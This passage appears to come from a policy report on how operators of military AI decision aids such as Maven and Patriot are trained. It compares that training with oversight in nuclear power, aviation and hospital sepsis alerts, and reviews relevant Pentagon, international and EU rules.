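A vendor that helps with exercise scenarios can influence trust as much as one that teaches. Patriot crews who practised without false tracks had no reason to doubt their screens, and a headquarters that practises with clean, current data will have no reason to doubt Maven. The director of SHAPE's Maven team called STEADFAST DUEL the first real test of the software in NATO's operational commands, so the vendor was helping to prepare an exercise that would also test its product.

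This arrangement makes sense because developers know how to load a fictional war into the software, and the exercise might not have worked without them. NATO officers directed it, and nothing suggests that Palantir made it easier. NATO could reduce that risk with little effort by having its own staff plant some outdated records and wrong labels without telling the company which ones.

### The US Army's eight-hour course

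The US Army has done more to bring the teaching in-house. It held train-the-trainer instruction at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, from 23 to 27 February 2026 (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). Senior instructors at the Army's Mission Command Center of Excellence then had to develop a standard eight-hour course for operators, with hands-on practice. The Army also planned to teach Maven to mid-career officers at its staff college.

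The Army official in charge of the training plan said units were receiving Maven so fast that "we need to deliver training as quickly as possible". If 50,000 new users each took the eight-hour course in classes of 24, the class size used for MADIS, they would need nearly 2,100 classes. Each of 11 training centres would have to run one almost every working day for nine months. Many of Maven's users belong to other services or need less instruction, but the estimate shows why armed forces turn to videos, train-the-trainer courses and vendor teams.

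Eight hours is very short compared with the 280 allowed for MADIS or the eight months it once took to qualify a Patriot officer. The comparison is somewhat unfair because those courses taught people most of a job, whereas many Maven users already know how to analyse images or plan artillery fire and only have to learn new software. Eight hours could also include useful practice with failures, since students in the spacecraft experiment encountered failures in 20-minute units. But the same day has to cover logging in, the map, the menus and the unit's procedures, and a course writer who runs out of time will probably cut the practice with failures before the lessons on menus.

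Stenson's article does not identify who taught the Army's instructors in February. The teachers could have come from Palantir, from NGA or from Army units that already used Maven. Instructors trained in a train-the-trainer course pass on what they were taught, so if the first teachers left out a weakness in Maven, the Army's instructors would have had to discover it themselves before they could teach others about it.

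The origins of a second course are clearer. In May 2026, instructors from 11 Army training complexes spent five days learning to build their own applications in Maven, as Stenson reported in *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (2026). A data scientist at the Center of Excellence who helped develop the course said much of it came from the 10th Mountain Division, which had already started similar training, so the Army wrote this course largely from its own experience. The instructors learned to import, transform and display data in Maven, and most were expected to teach soldiers back at their bases.

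Courses like this turn students into developers. One student, a technical writer and retired logistics officer, wanted to automate the writing of operations orders from a large collection of old ones. Another instructor said that staff officers would build tools to help with battle planning. Someone else in the unit will rely on those tools, and neither Palantir nor the Center of Excellence will know how they fail. The builder has no sales to protect but may be proud of the tool, and may move to another post within a year or two, leaving the unit without that person's knowledge of its faults.

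The Army's and NATO's descriptions of these courses emphasise speed, practical skills and building things. They don't mention teaching how often Maven is wrong, how to recognise old data, or when to reject a recommendation. This is weak evidence that the courses omit these topics, because public affairs staff write such articles to promote a programme and have little reason to describe a lesson on error rates, some of which may be classified. A syllabus or the final test would be much better evidence. So far, the Army has told the public how long the operator course should last, but not whether it teaches calibrated trust.

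### General-purpose language models

Vendors teach people to use ordinary chatbots more openly. The Pentagon gives its staff access to commercial language models through the website GenAI.mil. Google left Project Maven in 2018 but now teaches military personnel to use AI. According to Semper Admin, it hosts live online classes on the site about the basics of AI and building AI agents, and offers self-paced courses. Microsoft provides lessons and practical exercises on AI and its cloud services.

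Marines also have to complete a Basic AI Course by the end of 2026, and can take further courses from military schools. An earlier catalogue, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Available Artificial Intelligence and Data Management Training Solutions* (2025), listed the aim as a baseline of "basic awareness" for everyone. General lessons are a reasonable start, but they can also produce algorithm aversion, as they did with the Estonian students. A targeting analyst also can't learn from a general course which images Maven's models tend to mislabel.

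Google benefits when more people use AI agents, but its classes might still be good, because its staff know their own tools well and many new users would otherwise learn by trial and error. The classes probably leave out advice on when to avoid an agent altogether, which a military instructor could add in an hour.

Language models also complicate training because a buyer can replace the model without changing the interface. Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language functions. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which required contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Users who had learned where Claude made mistakes could not assume that its replacement would make the same ones, so users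 need new training when the model changes.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to *When Intelligence Fails*, a Just Security legal analysis, the strike killed at least 165 people, including pupils, teachers and parents, and a preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours, and many people asked whether AI had chosen the school.

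The intelligence error is the best-established part of the story. The building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and later had painted walls and a sports field visible from above. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as military. Central Command officers reportedly prepared coordinates from that listing without checking it against current images.

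The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says an analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries.

Accounts conflict on AI's role in the Iran school strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who thought the compound had probably been on a list people had compiled over decades and that AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had ended up on an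 AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But Klare also calls AI's role unclear and quotes officials who blamed "human error in wartime". Just Security also reports that officials thought an AI-assisted targeting system was unlikely to be the source of the error.

These accounts are partly compatible. People could have left the wrong label in the database, and Maven could then have displayed it to others, who trusted it more because it appeared in a modern system. Just Security raises this possibility, and investigators were reportedly examining it. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since it could have compared old and new images or searched the internet. That is plausible if someone had set it up to do so, but software that only took the label from the database would have repeated the error.

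The Pentagon has not publicly settled the matter. It opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but had not released the results, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress had demanded the findings.

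Leaks have supplied some of the missing information. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) reported, citing CNN, that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that target information was out of date. In September, Press TV published *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike on Minab* (2026), which cites officials involved in the inquiry. The Iranian state owns Press TV and has an obvious interest in the story, so these reports need confirmation.

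None of these accounts links the error to how people had learned to use Maven. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, comes closest. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He was criticizing how the military prepared targeting staff in general, a problem that no vendor's course caused. Shanahan also told Albergotti that future training would have to find the right balance between people and machines, which is advice rather than a finding about Minab.

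The Army's new courses can't explain the strike either. The train-the-trainer week ended the day before the strike, and the eight-hour course did not yet exist. Central Command's staff had been using Maven since at least 2024, so they must have learned it some other way, which these accounts do not describe.

Whether better training could have saved the school depends on which version of events is right. If the officers saw no warning, a habit of checking a record's age and looking at a recent image might have been enough, because the changes were visible. Training could not have shown them the analyst's note while it was in a separate system. US targeting doctrine already called for confirming a target's current status. Target vetting, a further check on the underlying intelligence, was optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

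If commanders did see warnings and bypassed them, they already had the information that such a lesson would teach them to look for, though training might have made them take it more seriously. Blocking any strike on an outdated record until a named person had checked a current image would be a more dependable safeguard, but on a day with more than 1,000 targets it would have required many more of the analysts that Shanahan could not find.

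## Who approves the course and examines the operator

No outside regulator oversees the US Army's eight-hour Maven course. At American nuclear plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each control-room operator, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry runs, inspects the training courses. Much of this system dates from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where the operators had trained on the reactor maker's simulator.

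### Three Mile Island

Metropolitan Edison, which ran the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, did not know enough to train its operators alone, so it paid the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), to do part of the training. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission, 1979) found that B&W was responsible only for its own part and that nobody closely coordinated the two companies' training. B&W's instructors did not know the exact procedures in use at the plant.

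Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out. It should have closed seconds later, but it stuck open for more than two hours. A light in the control room went out, which meant only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it had closed.

The reactor was now losing cooling water. No instrument measured how much water covered the core, so operators judged it by the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system. This usually works, but the stuck valve was on top of the pressurizer. As pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so its level rose while the reactor was losing water.

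Operators had learned not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without a cushion of steam at the top they could lose control of the pressure. When they saw the level rising, they cut back the emergency cooling pumps, which had started automatically. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

The Patriot crews of 2003 accepted a wrong classification from a computer. The Three Mile Island crew, by contrast, overrode an automatic system that was working correctly, because they trusted a gauge in conditions where it was misleading. Before the accident, B&W's simulator could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level together with falling pressure, so practice on it could not have taught them that the two could occur together.

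Training was not the only cause of the accident. A study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and their operators, also examined the design of the control room and the emergency procedures. A light that showed the valve's actual position might have prevented the accident without any additional training.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

The same misleading combination had appeared 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with another B&W reactor. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators turned off the emergency cooling. The incident did little harm because the reactor was running at low power and the crew found the leak after about 20 minutes.

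Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, later argued in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the fault was in what the Pennsylvania crew had learned. He has an obvious reason to defend them, since his own crew made the same mistake. But two crews at different plants are unlikely to have made it independently through carelessness, which supports his argument.

Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior B&W engineer wrote to colleagues that the Davis-Besse crew had been lucky and urged the company to give operators clear instructions. He proposed that operators stop the emergency pumps only when another cooling system had been supplying enough water steadily for ten minutes, or when pressure and temperature were back to normal. Other B&W staff worried that this might overfill the system, and the company had not settled the matter when the accident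 happened. According to the Kemeny Commission, no new instructions resulted from the memo.

Vendors often argue that they should teach because they hear about faults from all their customers. B&W did hear about this one, and it taught the operators who needed to know, but it did not put what it knew into the course. Protecting sales need not have been the reason, since the commission found that the NRC, which had no reactors to sell, had also disregarded earlier warnings. An independent body can neglect a warning for the same ordinary reasons as a vendor, such as a disagreement that nobody has the job of resolving.

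### Passing the government's exam

The operators at Three Mile Island held NRC licences, the plant's candidates had scored above the national average in the licensing exams, and the course met the NRC's standards. An outside examiner had therefore approved both the course and the operators, but the exam gave too little weight to the kind of accident they faced.

One reason was that candidates could fail the part on emergency procedures and still pass if their average was high enough. Suppose an exam has seven equal parts and a pass mark of 70%. Someone who scores 80% on six parts and 20% on emergencies averages 71% and gets a licence. In 1980 the NRC raised the overall pass mark to 80% and required at least 70% on each part. That candidate would have failed under the new rules.

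The practical test changed more. The NRC now examines candidates in a simulator that must closely match their own plant, a requirement that took full effect in 1991. Examiners include broken equipment and faulty instruments in the scenarios, so a candidate who trusts every gauge is likely to fail.

Licensed operators must also pass a practical test every year and a written exam at least every two years. Their employer runs both tests, and the NRC inspects them.

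Government exams have their own weaknesses. In 1981 operators at Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor cheated on the NRC's written exam, and the agency made the plant's candidates take it again. Since 1999 the NRC has also let utilities write the initial exams. It must approve each exam and its examiners still conduct the practical test, but a utility that writes the questions knows roughly what its course has to cover. This arrangement saves the agency work and lets people who know the plant set realistic problems. It also makes the NRC's approval more important, because a utility that writes both the course and the exam can omit the same material from both.

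### An institute funded by the plants it inspects

The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after the commission urged the industry to police its own standards. INPO's teams visit plants, watch the training and interview staff. A separate board then decides whether to accredit the courses. Its members include utility executives, educators and people nominated by the NRC. The board can also put a plant on probation or withdraw its accreditation.

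The obvious objection to INPO is that utilities fund it through membership dues, so an inspector who is too strict could annoy its funders. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential. This probably makes staff more willing to admit problems, but the public can't check whether the inspectors were too lenient.

In the 1980s the NRC relied heavily on INPO, encouraging utilities to seek its accreditation but issuing no binding training rules of its own. Public Citizen, a campaign group, sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had required the NRC to make training rules binding. The NRC's 1993 rule requires utilities to base their courses on an analysis of each job, test what trainees have learned, and revise the courses in light of trainees' later performance at work. The NRC still generally accepts INPO's accreditation as a way to comply.

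INPO's defenders point out that each utility has a strong interest in the others' safety, since an accident at one plant can lead regulators to shut down or restrict them all. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Unlike the vendor in the earlier example, the utilities bear much of the cost of a bad course themselves. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion.

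INPO's members are also mostly buyers of reactors. They might want cheap training, but they have no reason to make B&W's equipment look more reliable than it is. INPO is therefore largely independent of the vendor, though not of the employer.

The funding objection applies less well to the NRC, even though it recovers nearly all its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, because Congress sets the budget and the companies can't refuse to pay. For an outside examiner, the source of the money may matter less than whether the payer can withdraw it.

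Events at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, support both sides. INPO had criticised the plant's managers for years, but they had not fixed its problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's directors for changes, and the utility's top executives left the following year. INPO had seen the problem before the government acted, but its criticism had much more effect after the shutdown.

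### Evidence that the reforms worked

The average American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by 2000. Better operators probably contributed, but over the same period utilities also replaced equipment, improved maintenance and learned from one another's faults, and no group of plants kept the old training for comparison.

The absence of another meltdown is consistent with a large improvement in safety, but can't establish one alone. American utilities had accumulated roughly 500 years of operation across all their water-cooled power reactors before the accident, and have accumulated more than 4,000 since. Even if the risk had never changed, a single meltdown would have had about one chance in ten of happening in the earlier period. The record is even less able to show how much of any improvement came from licensing exams, simulators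 or INPO.

The changes to the simulators have the best support because they corrected an identifiable gap. A modern simulator can produce the readings that confused the crew, which B&W's simulator could not do. It is harder to tell whether INPO's visits add much to this, partly because of the confidentiality.

### How aviation regulators test a manufacturer's proposal

Aviation regulators test the manufacturer's proposed training on pilots. When a company develops a new version of an airliner, it proposes how much extra training pilots will need, and in the United States the FAA convenes a board of its own pilots and specialists to evaluate the proposal.

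In one kind of test, pilots qualified on the older version fly the new one without further lessons, to find out whether the two handle alike. In another, pilots take the proposed course and then must pass a flying check. If they struggle, the board can require more training or decide that the aircraft needs a separate qualification. It publishes its conclusions, including subjects instructors must emphasise. In Europe, the manufacturer must submit a minimum pilot syllabus, which the regulator approves as part of certifying the aircraft.

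Airlines then write their own courses, which the FAA also has to approve. The FAA evaluates the simulators separately. A government inspector may examine the pilot, or a check pilot whom the FAA has authorised and who often works for the same airline. So the manufacturer proposes the minimum, but it does not give the course final approval and need not take part in the exam.

Testing pilots who have taken the course is a more demanding check than reading the syllabus, because it shows the regulator whether the course produces pilots who can do the job. But a test with a small group is likely to miss uncommon problems. If ten pilots all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. The board also has to know what to test, and it did not know to test for MCAS on the 737 MAX.

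An evaluation like this would suit automated weapons well if the board included failures the vendor had not chosen. Soldiers would take the proposed course and then face friendly aircraft mislabelled as missiles. If many fired, the board would send the course back.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers part of this subject. The policy dates to November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the 2023 version is titled *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023).

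The directive requires each armed service to certify that its operators have had training in what a weapon can do and how to use it with "appropriate levels of human judgment". The service must also review its courses periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to interfere with it. That is a good description of what a course needs to teach for calibrated trust. But the directive sets no minimum hours or pass mark, and does not require courses to teach error rates. It also does not regulate who writes the course, so a service could certify operators whom the vendor had taught and tested.

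For some weapons, three senior officials must verify before deployment that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it. They can refuse approval. A working group advises them, and all its members must be government employees or serving military personnel, so vendors cannot be members. The Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness, who sets the department's training policy, is not on the list of members either.

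| Body | Who pays | What it can see | What it can refuse | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Nuclear companies, through compulsory fees | Plants, courses and exam papers | An operator's licence | Exam and inspection reports |
| INPO | Utilities, through dues | Plants and courses, in confidence | Accreditation | Little about individual plants |
| FAA | Taxpayers and air travellers | The aircraft, and what the manufacturer discloses | A proposed training level, or a pilot's licence | Evaluations of aircraft types |
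| Pentagon's senior reviewers | Taxpayers | What the armed service submits, plus advice from the working group | Approval to deploy a weapon | Very little |

The Pentagon's review is hard to assess because the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The review also has several exemptions. It does not cover weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, or supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks by "materiel" targets such as missiles. The second exemption appears to cover the missile-defence roles in which Patriot and Aegis crews shot down friendly aircraft. The services still have to train and certify those crews, but the three officials do not have to check the result.

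The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, which AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

The directive covers only weapon systems, so it mostly does not apply to decision aids such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would require a new definition and changes to training. An analyst checking Maven's yellow boxes might then need the same kind of certificate as a missile crew.

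Written rules also don't guarantee compliance. A congressional watchdog found that military AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in memorandum NSPM-11, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, so the directive's 2023 training clauses may no longer be current.

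Annual reviews could help, because AI systems change much faster than a policy on a ten-year cycle. But Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, was worried about the hurry. Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. He warned that weaker safeguards could cause friendly fire. Less testing would also damage training, because instructors can't teach error rates that nobody has measured.

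Human Rights Watch (2023) had already called the 2023 version an inadequate response to the legal and ethical problems of autonomous weapons. Its objection goes well beyond training, so a better course would not resolve it.

Congress may put parts of the policy into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. The bill would write the existing review into law, require weapons to record how they select targets, and create a repository of failures and near misses.

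The repository could do the most for training. After Three Mile Island, INPO and the NRC began to collect incident reports from every plant and circulate the lessons, so that another incident like the one at Davis-Besse would be harder to overlook. A military repository could circulate the lessons from a misclassification that only one battery had noticed. But B&W failed to act on a written warning, so someone would also need a duty to turn each report into a lesson by a deadline.

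The same bill would have the Pentagon's independent test office check that weapons work as expected. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, whereas the NRC's licensees cannot propose a smaller budget for their examiner.

### The Political Declaration and the EU AI Act

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. Its training clause says states should train people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand a system's capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgements in context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This clause applies to decision aids as well as weapons.

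This is broader than Directive 3000.09 and describes the problem more precisely, but the declaration is not legally binding and does not create an inspector. A government could endorse it and still count its analysts as trained after a vendor's two-hour course.

The EU AI Act is binding, and several of its articles deal with the people who use AI:

- Article 4, in its original form, requires organisations that supply or use AI to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy".
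- Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as some that police forces use. Suppliers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop them.
- Article 26 tells organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. A supplier could satisfy it with a clear display and a stop button, and leave the buyer to make sure operators know when to press the button. Article 26 gives the buyer that duty but does not specify how much training is necessary. Article 9 of the Act requires suppliers to consider training their customers where appropriate. European law therefore treats training by the supplier as a possible safety measure but does not require an independent check of the course.

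In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to weaken Article 4 of the EU AI Act. Companies would no longer have a direct duty to provide AI literacy, and governments and the Commission would encourage it instead. The proposal would also postpone the high-risk rules, originally due in August 2026. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states both backed delaying them to December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. None of these changes addresses who writes the course.

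| Rule | Does it require training? | What standard does it set? | Must training be independent of the vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Yes, for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Understanding the system's limits in realistic conditions | No |
| Political Declaration | It recommends training but does not bind states | Enough understanding to judge the context and reduce automation bias | No |
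| EU AI Act | Yes, in general terms | "Sufficient" literacy, and "necessary" training for overseers of high-risk systems | No |

American rules for accredited medical courses go further than all three, because they require independence from the seller, with limited exceptions.

The EU Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Once the rules take effect, the Act will require a European police force that buys high-risk software to analyse evidence to give the people overseeing it the necessary training, but it will not require this of an army that buys a decision aid for choosing targets, even from the same company.

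## How buyers can measure and teach reliability themselves

An army can test a decision aid and write its own course without a law requiring it to. It needs to know how often the system is wrong where its operators work, and how it has failed elsewhere. The course needs exercises in which the system makes mistakes, and instructors who gain nothing from sales. Someone has to measure the errors again after each major update. Hospitals have published the most about measuring errors, and the US Army has spent years building its own exercises for Patriot crews.

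### Epic's first sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells medical-records software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

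A University of Michigan team tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and in 2021 reported an AUC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes details of the test. At the alert setting the team studied, the model caught a third of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff who had learned Epic's figures would have expected much better performance.

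Some of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that the company defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to matter to patients. Two honest testers can therefore report different error rates for the same product, and a course should give the rate measured for what its students are trying to detect.

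The model's performance also varied by hospital, with an AUC ranging from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one study. It did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, so staff had the least reason to trust it in the hospitals where a good alert would have been most useful.

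### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new sepsis prediction model that hospitals can adjust with their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The first version's AUC was 0.65 to 0.84 in the same health systems.

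Epic's figures for the new model were therefore about right, and a doctor who still distrusts it because of the 2021 result probably trusts it too little. But in August 2025, when 731 hospitals were using the new version, more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first. Staff who change jobs may not know which version they are looking at.

The new version also behaved differently from place to place. Wong and colleagues worked out the score at which an alert would catch 60% of cases in each health system:

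| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients who had sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began before a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A score of 30 is more than twice the alert level in Michigan but would not trigger an alert at Emory. A national course therefore could not teach one score at which to act everywhere.

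MetroHealth had the best AUC, but an alert was more likely to be right in Oregon, where sepsis was over three times as common. As with the radar alarm, how often an alert is right depends partly on how common the event is. A hospital can use the AUC to choose between models, but nurses need to know that frequency for their own ward.

The last row shows when the absence of an alert should not reassure staff. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. If Michigan set the alert to catch 60% of the remaining cases, it would catch only about 42% of all cases, including the excluded ones.

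Hospitals also have to decide whether to evaluate a model per patient or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the new version of the sepsis model has an AUC of 0.86 when each patient counts once and 0.62 when every prediction counts. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to respond to the latest one, so the 0.86 figure could make them expect too much. Wong and colleagues estimated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

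### Testing a system before anyone relies on it

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the new version of the sepsis model before deciding whether to use it. The group ran the model for nearly six months in 2024 and hid the scores from its staff, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

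Hiding the scores avoids a problem that Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their study. Doctors who see an alert may order more tests and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert can appear more accurate than it is.

The AUC in Massachusetts was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care, so nurses in the same hospital should not all trust the model equally. A doctor who orders a lactate test often already suspects sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered one, the overall AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

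These studies show what a hospital should teach, but none measured whether staff relied on the alert more sensibly after being given the local figures.

An army could run a similar silent test of an air-defence system. In peacetime, it could record how the computer classifies aircraft already known to be friendly, without letting the results affect decisions. If the computer classified 3,000 independent tracks without a mistake, the army could be 95% confident that the error rate in those conditions was below about one in 1,000.

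Measuring how often the system misses an enemy is harder, because real enemy missiles are rare. The army needs test ranges and simulators for this, but a simulator can reproduce only the failures its designers know about.

### How the Army built exercises for Patriot crews

After the shootdowns of 2003, the Army gradually built more of its own training for judgement. Sherman (2012), in *Simulator helps ADA students train for fight*, describes a simulator at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, that the Army had worked on for eight years and that simulated a whole Patriot battalion. Instructors could replay a battle and show students what they had missed. Sherman does not mention exercises in which the computer mislabels a friendly aircraft, though the simulator could presumably have run them.

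The Army's air defence school also had doubts about how it decided what to teach. It asked the Army Research Institute, which studies training and behaviour, for an alternative to the usual lists of tasks. Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014) explain in *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* that such lists tend to leave out important decisions and how crew members depend on one another.

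The institute then developed the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer, a computer course for new crew members. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes its design and testing. The course was independent of Patriot's prime contractor but not of the arms industry, since Blankenbeckler and Stallings worked for Northrop Grumman, another weapons company.

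The team first watched crews train. A certification team that tested battalions before they went overseas ran the best exercises. It included retired Patriot specialists, who could add surprises during a simulated battle. Even in these exercises, crews mostly practised procedures and had to make a real decision only once or twice a day. When a crew did badly, instructors usually repeated the scenario or a close variation, so the crew could learn the right steps without learning why they were right.

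To find harder problems, the designers asked 26 experienced Patriot soldiers and civilian trainers about situations that had forced them to think. They identified nine kinds of problem, including a misclassified track, an enemy aircraft merging with a friendly one, and a fault that appears during an attack. They put these into five lessons about a fictional war in the south-eastern United States, using still pictures of a radar screen and public information about weapons. Students chose what to do and identified which facts had influenced them.

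The experts often disagreed about the right answers, so the designers had a panel of four agree on a response to each problem and scored students by how close they came to it. This is a sensible way to teach judgement when no answer is certain, but it measures only agreement with the experts. If the experts trust the computer too much in some situation, a student who does the same will score well.

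Twenty soldiers tried the course in a single session. They rated themselves significantly better afterwards in six of 11 areas, such as setting priorities and anticipating an enemy's intentions. But their average self-rating for countering misclassified tracks rose only from 3.7 to 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 7, which could have been due to chance. None of the 20 was a lieutenant, the rank that usually held the post responsible for firing decisions. The researchers had no comparison group and did not test the soldiers in a simulator later, so their evidence for the course is mainly that soldiers found it realistic and thought it had helped.

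It is unclear how widely the Army used the trainer. The institute gave copies to the air defence school, the certification team and two commands, but Graves and colleagues do not report that any of them made it compulsory. The U.S. Army's *PTG Suggested Preparation Resources* (2022), a reading list for the advanced Patriot Top Gun course, does not include it. Because the trainer was for beginners, this is only weak evidence that the Army had dropped it.

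Later interviews suggest that the original problem remained. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, asked 29 Patriot soldiers to rank eight problems by how much they could harm a mission. The soldiers ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works first and automation bias second to last. Most thought the Army's warnings had dealt with automation bias, but the technical specialists, who knew the system best, were more worried. The specialists were probably right, because a warning alone did little in the training experiments. Drzymala and colleagues recommended teaching crews why the system does what it does, and where its limits are, instead of adding more procedures.

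### What operational testers can learn about a course

In an operational test, ordinary soldiers use a new system on realistic missions. They have usually just taken the course that other units will take, so their mistakes can show what the course failed to teach.

The Army tested a Patriot upgrade with soldiers in June 2022. In *Air defenders test newest Patriot missile upgrades*, a sergeant who took part says the new interface would make soldiers much easier to train, because they would need to know key words instead of memorising a database. But a system can become easier to operate without helping crews recognise when to doubt it. To measure whether crews can do that, testers have to include false tracks and count how many crews accept them.

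The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, oversees the testing of major weapons and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. In its annual report for 2013, it concluded that training had not prepared Patriot operators for complex engagements in tests of two successive software versions. It added that the problem was made worse by many experienced operators moving to units with THAAD, another missile-defence system.

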